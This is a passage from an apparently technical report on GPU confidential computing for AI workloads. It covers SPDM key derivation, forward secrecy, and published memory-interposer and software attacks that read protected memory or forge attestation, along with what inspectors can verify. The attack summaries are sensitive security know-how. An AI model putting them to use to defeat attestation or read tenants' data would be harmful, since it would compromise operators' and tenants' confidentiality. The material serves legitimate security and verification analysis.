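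Real sessions use far larger numbers. The SPDM specification refers to a published set of Diffie-Hellman primes, the smallest of which has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Each end still needs only a few thousand multiplications, because repeated squaring reaches a huge power quickly. The recorder has no comparable shortcut for reversing the calculation. SPDM also supports elliptic curves, which give similar protection with shorter numbers. On a 256-bit curve, the best known general attack for an ordinary computer takes about $2^{128}$ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that NVIDIA uses Diffie-Hellman but don't specify the numbers or curve.

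### Deriving 44 keys from one secret

The two ends don't encrypt data with the shared secret itself. They feed it into a one-way function to produce separate keys for separate jobs. In simplified form, with $S$ for the secret and $T$ for the transcript of the handshake, each key is

$$K_{\text{label}} = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(S,\ \text{label} \,\|\, \mathrm{hash}(T)\big)$$

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret as input. The driver and the GPU have the same secret and transcript, so they derive the same keys without sending them. A different label gives an unrelated key, and nobody can use one key to work out the secret or another key. Including the transcript also protects against tampering, because an altered handshake message would leave the two ends with different keys. The full SPDM scheme passes through several intermediate secrets and keeps the two directions of traffic separate.

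Gu and colleagues found that an H100 session derives 44 keys in this way.

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Channels from CUDA programs (2) and from kernel drivers (2), commands to wipe memory (2) | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with four keys per engine | 32 |
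| Total | | 44 |

Copy engines move large blocks of data in and out of the GPU's memory. In each engine, CUDA and the kernel drivers have separate pairs of keys, with one key for incoming data and one for outgoing data. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its keys protect only the traffic sent to it. These keys also come in pairs, with one key for encryption and the other only for detecting tampering.

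The total number of keys depends on the driver version. Older drivers reused one of the SEC2 keys when they sent commands to wipe memory. Newer drivers have a separate pair of keys for these commands, although Gu and colleagues found that the encryption key in that pair was still unused.

To read a tenant's prompts or model weights, a verifier would mainly need the 16 copy-engine keys that CUDA uses. The shared secret would be even more useful, because anyone who had it and the handshake messages could derive all 44 of the session's keys. Each GPU has its own session, so if the same scheme applies when a virtual machine has eight GPUs, the driver holds 352 keys derived from eight secrets.

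### Where the copies are

On the GPU, each engine holds the keys for its own traffic. The host cannot read the protected part of the GPU's memory, and a hardware firewall hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers from it. When Gu and colleagues scanned the whole register space from the host with confidential mode on, 99.78% of reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned a value. NVIDIA has not documented the purpose of most of these fields. The researchers raised this as a concern but did not report finding a key in any of them.

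The virtual machine holds the other copy of every key. The kernel driver negotiates the shared secret, derives the keys and passes some of them on. One set goes to a second kernel driver, which moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. Another set goes to CUDA, which runs as part of the tenant's program and encrypts data with the OpenSSL library.

Gu and colleagues substituted a modified copy of OpenSSL on an H100 system, which let them see the keys that CUDA was using and match them to the derived keys. Their experiment shows that a tenant with ordinary tools can read these keys while the session lasts. Asad and Grunseid's trace of a B200 showed only that the key was probably in memory the tenant controls.

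The operator can't do the same from outside, because the CPU encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a key made for that machine alone.

### Sending data and replacing keys

When the tenant loads model weights onto the GPU, CUDA encrypts them with a copy engine's key for incoming data before they enter the bounce buffer. Results return under the key for outgoing data. (Gu and colleagues saw CUDA obtain these keys but had to infer parts of this path, since CUDA is closed.)

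Each channel counts its messages and uses the count to set the nonce. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver relies on its own count and ignores any nonce sent with a message, so a replayed message fails the check. This makes a recording slightly harder to decrypt, even with the right key, because whoever decrypts it must also reconstruct each message's nonce by counting from the channel's starting value. If the recording has gaps, they can try successive values until the tag matches.

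No nonce may repeat with the same key, so the key has to change before the nonces run out. NVIDIA's nonces have 96 bits, and a channel sending a billion messages per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to use them all. Cryptographers recommend changing keys much earlier, because the encryption weakens slightly as one key encrypts more data. NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically and lets the user change the policy, but the white paper does not give the default interval.

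SPDM's own procedure for replacing keys produces each new secret from the old one:

$$S_{i+1} = \mathrm{HKDF}(S_i,\ \text{"upd"})$$

HKDF is a key-derivation function built from HMAC. Both ends derive new encryption keys from $S_{i+1}$ and delete the old ones. Somebody who steals $S_{i+1}$ can't compute $S_i$ and so can't read earlier traffic. But the procedure adds no new randomness, so somebody who steals $S_i$ can compute every later secret until the next full handshake, however often the keys are replaced. It's unclear whether NVIDIA uses this procedure or one of its own for its 44 keys.

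### Teardown

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the ephemeral keys "are destroyed when a VM is torn down or a GPU is reset." The software cleans up the GPU's state before the virtual machine shuts down. Gu and colleagues describe a reset in which SEC2 deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access that memory again.

SPDM also has a message for ending a session, after which both sides remove the session's secrets from memory. The driver's copies disappear with the virtual machine. Some of the virtual machine's data may remain in the server's memory chips, but only as ciphertext, and the CPU has discarded the key needed to decrypt it.

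A session might last for weeks, because a virtual machine that serves a model can run that long and nothing in this scheme forces a new handshake at fixed intervals. If a verifier issues a challenge during that time, the keys to the requested data may still exist. After shutdown, the keys are gone, so the same challenge can no longer be answered by decrypting the data.

### The argument for forward secrecy

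Forward secrecy means that stealing a long-term key does not reveal the keys of past sessions. Some methods of agreeing on keys lack it. In older versions of TLS, for example, a user's device could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term public key. Anyone who recorded the session and stole the server's private key years later could decrypt the secret and use it to decrypt the whole session.

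SPDM's Diffie-Hellman handshake avoids this. The argument has four premises:

1. **Fresh randomness.** Both ends choose new, unpredictable private values for every session.
2. **Signing only.** The GPU's long-term key signs the handshake and plays no part in computing the shared secret.
3. **Deletion.** After the session, both ends delete their private values, the shared secret and every key derived from it, including all copies.
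4. **A hard problem.** Nobody can compute the shared secret from the two public values.

*Conclusion:* after the session, somebody who has a complete recording and the GPU's long-term key still can't obtain the session keys.

To get the keys, a thief would have to find a surviving copy, reconstruct a private value, use the long-term key, or solve the mathematical problem. If the premises are true, none of these will work. Guessing a 256-bit AES key directly is even less realistic than attacking the handshake. But some of the premises are less certain than others.

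#### Fresh randomness

An attacker needs to predict only one of the two private values. In the small example, someone who knew that the driver had chosen 6 could compute the secret without knowing the GPU's choice. The session is therefore only as safe as the weaker of the two random number generators. The tenant can inspect the one in the virtual machine, but the GPU's is inside closed hardware, so an outsider has to trust NVIDIA's design.

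The SPDM standard permits some weak randomness. Cremers and colleagues point out that it allows a counter in place of a random number at some stages, and that a device may lose its count when it resets. They also found that in a separate mode, for devices that already share a secret key, the responding device may leave out its random number, so only a short session identifier prevents reuse of session keys. Each side contributes two bytes to the identifier, which gives the responding device only 65,536 values to choose from. An attacker who replays old messages until the identifier recurs can make the device derive the same session keys again.

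#### Signing only

On the H100, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports. Both keys can last as long as the hardware, but their published role is to prove identity. Somebody who stole the signing key could impersonate the GPU in future sessions but could not use the key to recover the private value from an old session.

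The premise fails in SPDM's shared-key mode, where the devices skip Diffie-Hellman and derive their session keys from the shared key plus values that they send in the open. Anyone who records those values and later steals the shared key can recover the session. A cluster inventory should therefore state the mode of each SPDM link. NVIDIA's white paper describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange between driver and GPU, so the premise appears to hold there.

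#### Deletion

This is the hardest of the four premises to check. NVIDIA's statement that it destroys the keys is plausible, and the company would have little reason to keep them. But the GPU's firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues based their description of key deletion on NVIDIA's patents, so their description doesn't independently confirm the statement. Attestation identifies the firmware but can't show that the firmware deleted a key.

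The copies in the virtual machine are a separate problem because the tenant can read CUDA's keys and could have saved them on purpose. The premise that the keys are gone is false if even one copy survives. If the operator is also the tenant, a verifier can't rule out that the operator has kept a set.

#### A hard problem, and quantum computers

An attacker who can compute a discrete logarithm can read an old session without breaking AES. Cryptographers believe this computation is infeasible on ordinary computers because many attempts to find a fast method have failed, but nobody has proved that no such method exists.

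Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly, for both large primes and elliptic curves. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but an attacker can record traffic now and wait for one. If the recording includes the handshake, the machine could recover the shared secret from the two public values, and with it everything the two ends derived from that secret. AES with 256-bit keys would be much harder to break, since the best known quantum attack would still need about $2^{128}$ steps.

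Version 1.4.0 of DMTF's SPDM standard supports ML-KEM as an alternative to Diffie-Hellman, to help protect recorded sessions from future quantum computers. One end sends a fresh public key, and the other uses it to wrap a random secret that only the first can unwrap. ML-KEM relies on a different mathematical problem, which no known quantum method can solve quickly. The standard also offers two signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. These only have to prevent forgery during the handshake and don't keep a recording secret. That depends on the key exchange, which has to resist attack for as long as anybody keeps the data.

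The GPUs in service probably don't have this protection. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) reports that the SPDM library NVIDIA developed for its firmware implements part of version 1.1.0, which dates from July 2020. According to the feature list of libspdm, the reference implementation, that version included messages for exchanging keys, updating them and ending a session. ML-KEM became a US standard only in 2024, and NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025, which covers both Hopper and Blackwell, still describes Diffie-Hellman. NVIDIA could have changed the firmware since, but it's safest to assume that a future quantum computer could break a recorded handshake from either generation.

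The verifier can't use this method, because an inspection can't wait for the machine when nobody knows when it will be built. A tap at the edge of the building would also miss the handshake, which takes place inside the server. The possibility of later decryption is more of a problem for the operator, who may object to letting a rival keep its ciphertext. Cankaya's scheme avoids this objection by having the operator store the data and giving the verifier only hashes.

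### What the published proofs cover

A flaw in the order or meaning of the messages could expose a session even if the cryptography is sound. Cremers and colleagues looked for such flaws in SPDM 1.2.1 with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or produces an attack. Its models assume that the cryptography is perfect and that the attacker has full control over the network. The protocol was too large for a single model, so the researchers split it into four.

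Within these limits, they proved that a device can authenticate itself to its partner and that an attacker never learns the secret from the handshake. If only the GPU identifies itself, the secrecy result holds only for the driver's side. An attacker can still open its own session with the GPU, because the GPU doesn't verify who is at the other end, but that does not expose an honest driver's session.

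The proof of forward secrecy covers only key replacement within one session, showing that stealing the current secret doesn't reveal the one before it. A computer with 756 gigabytes of memory couldn't complete even this proof until the researchers restricted each party to performing each step once per session. Their list of attacks doesn't include theft of a device's signing key after a session has ended, which is the case that matters for an old recording. Nothing in the analysis suggests that SPDM would fail in that case, but confidence that it wouldn't rests on the Diffie-Hellman argument rather than the proof.

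The same researchers later combined all the modes in one model and found a flaw, which they described in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024). An attacker with no keys could begin a handshake in the certificate mode and finish it in the shared-key mode, and the device would then treat the attacker as a partner that had proved knowledge of the shared key. The researchers carried out the attack on libspdm, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. DMTF corrected both the standard and the code, and the researchers proved authentication and secrecy of the handshake in every mode of the corrected protocol.

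An attacker could not have used this flaw to decrypt an old recording, because the attack requires taking part in the handshake while it happens. Cremers and colleagues didn't report an attack on a GPU, and NVIDIA's session uses the Diffie-Hellman mode. But a widely supported standard had contained a critical error for years, and the error remained after the first round of proofs. The proofs also leave out functions that SPDM allows each manufacturer to define. Cremers and colleagues warn that such a function could undermine the protocol if it reuses the protocol's secrets. NVIDIA derives its 44 keys outside the part of the system that the researchers modelled, so no published proof covers them.

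### Keys for NVLink and inline PCIe encryption

Much less is known about the other encrypted links in a server. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't explain which component creates Blackwell's NVLink keys, whether each pair of GPUs has its own key, or how often the keys change. The statement about destroying keys explicitly mentions only those that protect the virtual machine's and the GPU's memory, though it may well apply to NVLink keys too.

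Gu and colleagues sketch how NVLink encryption could work. Each pair of GPUs would share keys. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, and the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack would form 2,556. The sender would leave ciphertext in an unprotected part of GPU memory for the receiver to collect. The researchers had no Blackwell GPU to test, and NVIDIA's use of dedicated encryption circuits suggests that the real design may not store ciphertext in memory this way. If the switches also decrypt traffic, GPUs might share keys with the switches instead of with each other.

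The general scheme for inline PCIe encryption is public because it follows industry standards. Gu and colleagues describe a trusted manager on the CPU's side and a counterpart inside the GPU, which use SPDM to authenticate the GPU and set up a secure channel. The forward-secrecy argument would also apply to the PCIe encryption keys if the SPDM session uses Diffie-Hellman or ML-KEM and the ports delete their keys.

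Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in version 6.19, released in February 2026. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't specify how many PCIe keys there are, how long they last or how often they are replaced. Until NVIDIA publishes these details, or somebody reverse-engineers a newer GPU's software as Gu and colleagues did with the H100's, the "nobody, by design" entries for these links are based on what the hardware is meant to do, not on observation of the keys.

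## What the operator and the manufacturer can still get

Confidential computing largely prevents an operator from reading a tenant's session if the operator controls only the software and knows of no flaw in the processor. The usual argument is that the keys never leave protected hardware. Asad and Grunseid give a typical version for Intel and NVIDIA machines, in which the host software never possesses the keys to the tenant's memory and the hardware detects tampering, including the replay of old data. This protection fails on several current processors if the operator can open the server, and it always depends on the manufacturer's honesty.

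Before a session starts, the operator or the manufacturer can make it less protected than it looks. While the session runs, its keys are somewhere in the machine, and someone with the right access may be able to copy them. If nobody tampered with the session, no key is left to copy after it ends.

| | Before the session | During the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, software only | Forge attestation, if the processor has a suitable flaw | Save ciphertext; watch timing and message sizes; read memory, if the processor has a suitable flaw | Read only what it copied earlier, or what copied keys unlock |
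| Operator, opening the server | Steal an attestation key and pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE | Read data and session keys in the CPU's memory, on affected hardware | Same as above |
| Manufacturer | Certify a false device; sign firmware that leaks keys or makes them predictable | Collect what such firmware leaks; possibly sign a malicious update that the operator installs mid-session | Nothing, if the firmware was honest |

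### The certificate chain

A signature on an attestation report is only useful if the tenant knows whose key made it. On an H100, the chain starts from the device identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip, which only the SEC2 security processor can read. Gu and colleagues found five certificates between a report and NVIDIA's root authority:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the tenant's software gets it |
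|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA itself | A local copy, in place of the driver's |
| Model | The next certificate down | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | The device identity key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | The attestation key | The GPU |
| Attestation | The signature on the report | The GPU |

The tenant's software uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The report has room for 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings. The software compares these with reference values, also signed by NVIDIA, that it downloads from another of the company's services.

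So NVIDIA both identifies the device and sets the standard it has to meet. NVIDIA could make a genuine GPU fail attestation by revoking a certificate, which would give NVIDIA's home government some leverage in a dispute over an inspection.

Firmware signing gives NVIDIA a separate power. It stops the operator from installing modified firmware, but NVIDIA can change the code that negotiates session keys at any time without altering the chip, because it ships much of that code with its driver releases.

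### A false device, or firmware that leaks

NVIDIA could generate an identity key on an ordinary computer, issue the usual certificates for it, and use that computer to imitate a GPU. Attestation would succeed, and the computer would hold the session keys because it took part in the key exchange with the tenant's driver. NVIDIA would still need somebody to connect that computer to the tenant's virtual machine, so this works only if the manufacturer and the operator cooperate or are the same company, as they are for Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

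Firmware that leaked keys would reach further, because it would affect every genuine GPU that installed it. It could hide the keys in ordinary traffic. A subtler version would choose the GPU's private Diffie-Hellman value from a sequence that NVIDIA can predict, so it would not need to send the keys. NVIDIA could then decrypt any recording that included the handshake, and nothing in the recording would look unusual.

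Attestation offers some protection against special firmware that NVIDIA might build for one target, because its hash would differ from everyone else's and a careful tenant might notice. It would not expose the same flaw in a general release, whose hash would match the published reference values everywhere. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has done any of this, but a hostile government would ask whether it could.

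None of these powers helps NVIDIA decrypt an honest session that has already ended, even if the operator stored the ciphertext. Because of forward secrecy, neither NVIDIA's signing keys nor the device identity key would reveal the old session keys, and new firmware can't recover keys that the GPU has deleted.

An honest start may not protect a confidential virtual machine for its whole session. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD's server processors can load new security firmware while the system is running. That firmware runs on the small processor that manages the keys for memory encryption. If AMD signed a malicious update and the operator installed it during the session, the two together might be able to read the virtual machine. Shen and Qin did not test this attack, which is inferred from the design.

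### Secrets that the manufacturer might keep

Gu and colleagues don't establish whether NVIDIA keeps a copy of a chip's device identity key after production.

AMD's system offers a clue. Each AMD chip contains a root seed, from which it derives the key that signs its attestation reports. The signing key depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, with a single version number $v$ and a hash function $H$:

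$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware version $v$ gets a key derived from $s_v$. Someone who steals $s_5$ can hash it to get $s_4$, but can't get $s_6$ because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore can't pretend to be running a newer version.

Tenants download the matching certificate from AMD, using the chip's identifier and its firmware version. AMD can apparently supply certificates for firmware it released long after selling the chip. This suggests that AMD either keeps the seed or prepared the later keys in advance, though Shen and Qin don't establish which. A verifier would have to ask AMD, NVIDIA and Intel directly, and would have little means of checking their answers.

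A manufacturer that controls the root certificate can already vouch for any device it likes, so keeping a copy of a chip's secret would mainly let it impersonate that particular chip. A verifier with a list of approved chips would catch an unknown false device but not a copy of an approved one. The copied secret could only sign reports, so it wouldn't let the manufacturer decrypt an old session.

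### Cheap devices on the memory bus

The operator has physical access to the server, which the manufacturer usually lacks. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have attacked TEEs with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They tested Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole confidential virtual machines, and Intel's older SGX, which protects a part of a single program, called an enclave.

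All three encrypt the server's memory in a weaker way than AES-GCM encrypts network traffic. The ciphertext depends only on the key $K$, the address $a$ and the data $P$:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

The memory encryption doesn't use a new nonce for each write, so identical data at the same address always gives identical ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can see when a value repeats and sometimes work out what it is. The processor also can't distinguish current ciphertext from old ciphertext, because both decrypt correctly.

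Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have the first weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel changed the encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers. AI workloads need that much memory, so Intel cannot simply return to the earlier encryption.

In the 2025 WireTap attack, researchers passively monitored memory traffic on SGX servers with DDR4, the older generation of server memory, and extracted the key used to authenticate the machine in attestation. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000.

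Battering RAM, published at about the same time, was an active attack, also on DDR4. Its interposer redirected memory accesses, which let the researchers read and change SGX-protected memory. The Hacker News (2025) gives the cost as $50. According to a KU Leuven statement (2025), maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues again spent under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted the key that Intel certifies for attestation from a fully updated Intel machine in good standing. With it, they could sign attestation reports for software running on any computer, even without a TEE. They also extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors,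 despite a recent AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the host software.

In the same experiments, the researchers also bypassed NVIDIA's confidential computing without taking a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another, which let them pass the check while running GPU workloads with no protection. The GPU's signature was valid, but the tenant could learn nothing from it about the machine running the workload.

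*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented the first active attack on DDR5. Its interposer drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data without detecting the error. The parts cost $159, the device runs at full memory speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. This contradicts the statement that the hardware detects replay, at least for an attacker who can open the server.

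On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read the memory of another confidential virtual machine in plaintext and then restored its original state, leaving its attestation unchanged. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running someone else's trusted software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), reading the victim's memory worked only in TDX's default mode. The forged attestation also worked in a stricter optional mode. AMD's SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to dropped writes, but the most detailed results are for Intel.

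### From the CPU's memory to the GPU's traffic

These devices don't fit an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, whose memory is in the same package as the processor and has no slots. The weak point is the CPU's memory, where the virtual machine at the other end of the connection keeps its copies of the session keys.

An operator who could read that memory during the session, before shutdown, would therefore also get the GPU session keys. If the operator had been saving ciphertext from the bounce buffer, those keys would decrypt the saved data as far back as the last key change. This is an inference from separate experiments, not a demonstrated attack on a GPU session.

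The operator has to collect the data while the session runs, but it can analyze the data later. A passive device could record memory traffic during the session, but installing it after shutdown would achieve nothing, since no traffic under the old keys would be left to observe.

An operator that steals an attestation key can forge attestation reports from then on, though the key doesn't let it decrypt earlier data. A tenant who accepts a forged report sends its data to an unprotected machine, and the operator can read the whole session. The operator could also remove the interposer after stealing the key, so an inspector who opened the server a year later would find nothing.

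TEE.fail describes an attack on Secret, a blockchain whose participants share a single master key inside their enclaves. The attack extracted a private key from one participant's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Since the master key doesn't change with each session, whoever has it can presumably also read data that the network encrypted earlier. A private AI service would have the same problem if users encrypted their requests to a key that the TEE kept for months, so the verifier needs to know how long each key lasts.

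### Attacks by software alone

Some operators wouldn't need to open the server. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had released to fix security flaws. The attack started from a weakness AMD had disclosed in 2021. An update can't remove that weakness, because it is in code built permanently into the chip. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on the earlier weakness.

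*Mior*, a software attack published in September 2026, interferes with how an AMD processor sets up its protections at startup. Malicious host software can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another AMD processor flaw, which lets privileged software recover parts of a protected machine's state from data left in the processor's cache.

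Even without a flaw of this kind, the operator can learn something from outside. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) study what the host can observe of an Intel TDX virtual machine, which still shares physical hardware with it. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable in shared memory. The duration of some transfers also reveals their approximate size.

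| Research | Hardware tested | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys | Live data, future trust |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, DDR4 | $50 | Access to protected memory; on SGX, a route to attestation keys | Live data, future trust |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; other secret keys inside TEEs | Live data, future trust; past data if a long-lived key protected it |
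| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, plaintext memory and forged attestation | Live data, future trust |
| Shen and Qin | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | The chip's root seed | Future trust |
| *Mior* | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Access to protected memory; forged attestation | Live data, future trust |
| *SKYFALL* | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Parts of a protected machine's state | Live data |

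No entry in the table gives an operator the ephemeral keys of a session that ended before the attack began.

### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD mostly answered that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security vulnerability. After the TEE.fail attack extended the results to DDR5 memory, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms, and left the policy unchanged.

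AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

Intel recommended its stricter memory mode, which adds a cryptographic check on the data, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That advice was reasonable in October 2025, but DDRop has since shown that the stricter mode doesn't prevent forged attestation. A complete fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't correct the encryption on existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

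AMD does sell protection against physical attacks, but in embedded processors for security-critical systems, not in the server CPUs that host AI accelerators. In November 2026 it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal embedded chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attackers a design should withstand, covers a more capable attacker. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the host, intercept and change traffic between CPU and GPU, reprogram the GPU's firmware storage and remove the GPU from the server. The model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks," such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

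That exclusion would be reasonable if the attacker were a criminal with a stolen GPU, but a state that owns thousands of GPUs can ruin some while its laboratories learn how to extract a secret from one. No published work shows that anyone has done this to an H100, and published attacks suggest that going through the CPU would be easier.

Proposals built on this hardware tend to exclude the same attacks that its threat model does. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of AI models, assumes the H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks that use memory interposers or physically swap GPUs.

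### When the operator owns the building

The exclusions make sense for an ordinary cloud customer. A hospital that rents servers from Google mainly wants protection from other customers, hackers and perhaps a dishonest employee. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, which keep strangers away from the memory slots. It also estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes once somebody is inside, and argues that only physical security protects the attestation keys.

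In an inspection, the guards work for the party under suspicion. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that their device could be installed by insiders, through supply-chain tampering or through access compelled by a government. A government that runs its own cluster needs none of these, because its technicians can open a server at any time.

Cost would not be much of an obstacle either. Reading live data requires equipment in each server, possibly several devices, because the TEE.fail setup could observe only one memory channel at a time. At $159 each, 10,000 DDRop devices would cost about $1.6 million, far less than a large AI cluster. The labour and the risk of a leak would probably matter more. Forging attestation costs even less, because one stolen Intel key can sign reports for any number of computers until Intel revokes it.

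The industry's main response has been to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services now verify that a TEE is in a recognised cloud data centre, or accept only particular CPUs from a list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they guard. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of machines they control. These measures help a customer who trusts the cloud company and worries about everyone else. They do not help a verifier who worries about the operator, because the verifier already knows that the machine is in the operator's building.

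Attestation has trouble establishing even the location of the machine a tenant is connected to. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a different, compromised machine. The tenant checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to the attacker's. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

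### Whether outsiders can audit the hardware

A verifier who doesn't want to take the manufacturer's word would have to examine the chip, but manufacturers give outsiders little to examine. NVIDIA's diagrams show the H100's security processors, but Gu and colleagues found almost no public description of what they do. An NVIDIA talk attributes attestation to one of these processors, while the company's patents attribute it to another. Both are inside the protected area, so the difference may not affect security, but outside experts could not establish which component signs the attestation reports.

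Publishing source code helps outsiders find flaws. AMD released part of its security firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin note that an outside researcher then found several flaws, including typing errors and missing input checks. But an auditor who checked all the published firmware would have missed the weaknesses that exposed Milan's root seed, because they were in the permanent boot code and the circuit that controls the chip's fuses. AMD publishes no documentation on how it protects the seed.

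Even full documentation wouldn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to avoid needing such proof, but a TEE needs it because the tenant's data and the secret keys are inside the one chip that everybody has to trust.

### What the verifier can conclude about the key

When challenged, an operator may say that the traffic came from a protected session and that it cannot have the key. This is true only if the chip and its firmware worked as claimed, nobody exploited a flaw or attached equipment to the memory during the session, and the tenant kept no copy of the key. A valid attestation report supports the first condition, provided the verifier trusts the manufacturer and nobody has stolen a signing key. It contains no evidence about what was attached to the memory slots or what the tenant saved.

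Rival states will have trouble agreeing even on the part that attestation covers. Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese cluster built with American chips. They may trust the manufacturer, but the operator has had years of private access to the servers and could have stolen an attestation key. The operator may suspect that the firmware leaks data to Washington. If Chinese inspectors visit an American cluster, the manufacturer and the operator both answer to the American government, whose promises the inspectors are checking.

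An operator who says "we cannot decrypt this" may well be telling the truth, since most operators have no reason to attack their own machines and the key is gone after an honest session. But a verifier who arrives later can't distinguish an operator who never had the key from one who copied it and is withholding it. It would be a mistake to design an inspection that depends on the operator breaking its own hardware to recover a key, or to accept the operator's claim as settling the challenge.

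## What can be checked when the key is gone

Suppose a verifier challenges traffic from a protected session that ended a year ago. The operator produces the stored ciphertext, and its hash matches the commitment from the tap, so these are the bytes that crossed the link. But the driver and the GPU deleted the key when the session ended. Without the key, the verification cluster can't determine whether the bytes are the encrypted form of the declared workload, even if the declaration is true and the recomputation is perfect.

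### Comparing plaintext with ciphertext

In a protected session, the operator never had the customer's question in readable form. Before the cluster can recompute anything, the tenant or the customer has to supply the question. If one of them does, the check has three steps:

1. The cluster loads the recorded ciphertext $C$.
2. It runs the declared model on the question and gets an answer, the plaintext $P$.
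3. It encrypts $P$ under the session's key $K$ and nonce $N$, and tests whether the result equals the recording:

$$\mathrm{Enc}_K(N, P) \overset{?}{=} C$$

The cluster can't carry out the third step because $K$ no longer exists. It may still be able to work out the nonce, since an H100's channels set the nonce by counting messages. Decrypting $C$ and comparing the result with $P$ would also require $K$, as would checking the tag.

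A single encrypted byte illustrates the problem. AES-GCM combines each byte of plaintext with one byte of keystream, the scrambled output of AES. Suppose the recorded byte is DD in hexadecimal. Computers store the letter A as 41 and B as 42.

| Plaintext | Keystream byte it would need | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| A (41) | 9C | DD |
| B (42) | 9F | DD |

A recomputation that yields A matches the recorded byte DD if the keystream byte was 9C, and one that yields B matches if it was 9F. Each of the 256 possible plaintext bytes has a keystream byte that would turn it into DD, and only someone with the key can tell which keystream byte the sender used.

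For longer messages, the byte example is misleading. It suggests that a ciphertext fits every message of the same length, which would be true only if the sender had picked the whole keystream at random. AES generates the keystream from a 256-bit key, so for a given nonce there are at most $2^{256}$ keystreams, far fewer than there are long messages. A wrong key has a chance of about $2^{-128}$ of turning one 16-byte block of $P$ into the matching block of $C$. The expected number of wrong keys that fit $n$ blocks is therefore

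$$2^{256} \times 2^{-128n} = 2^{256-128n}$$

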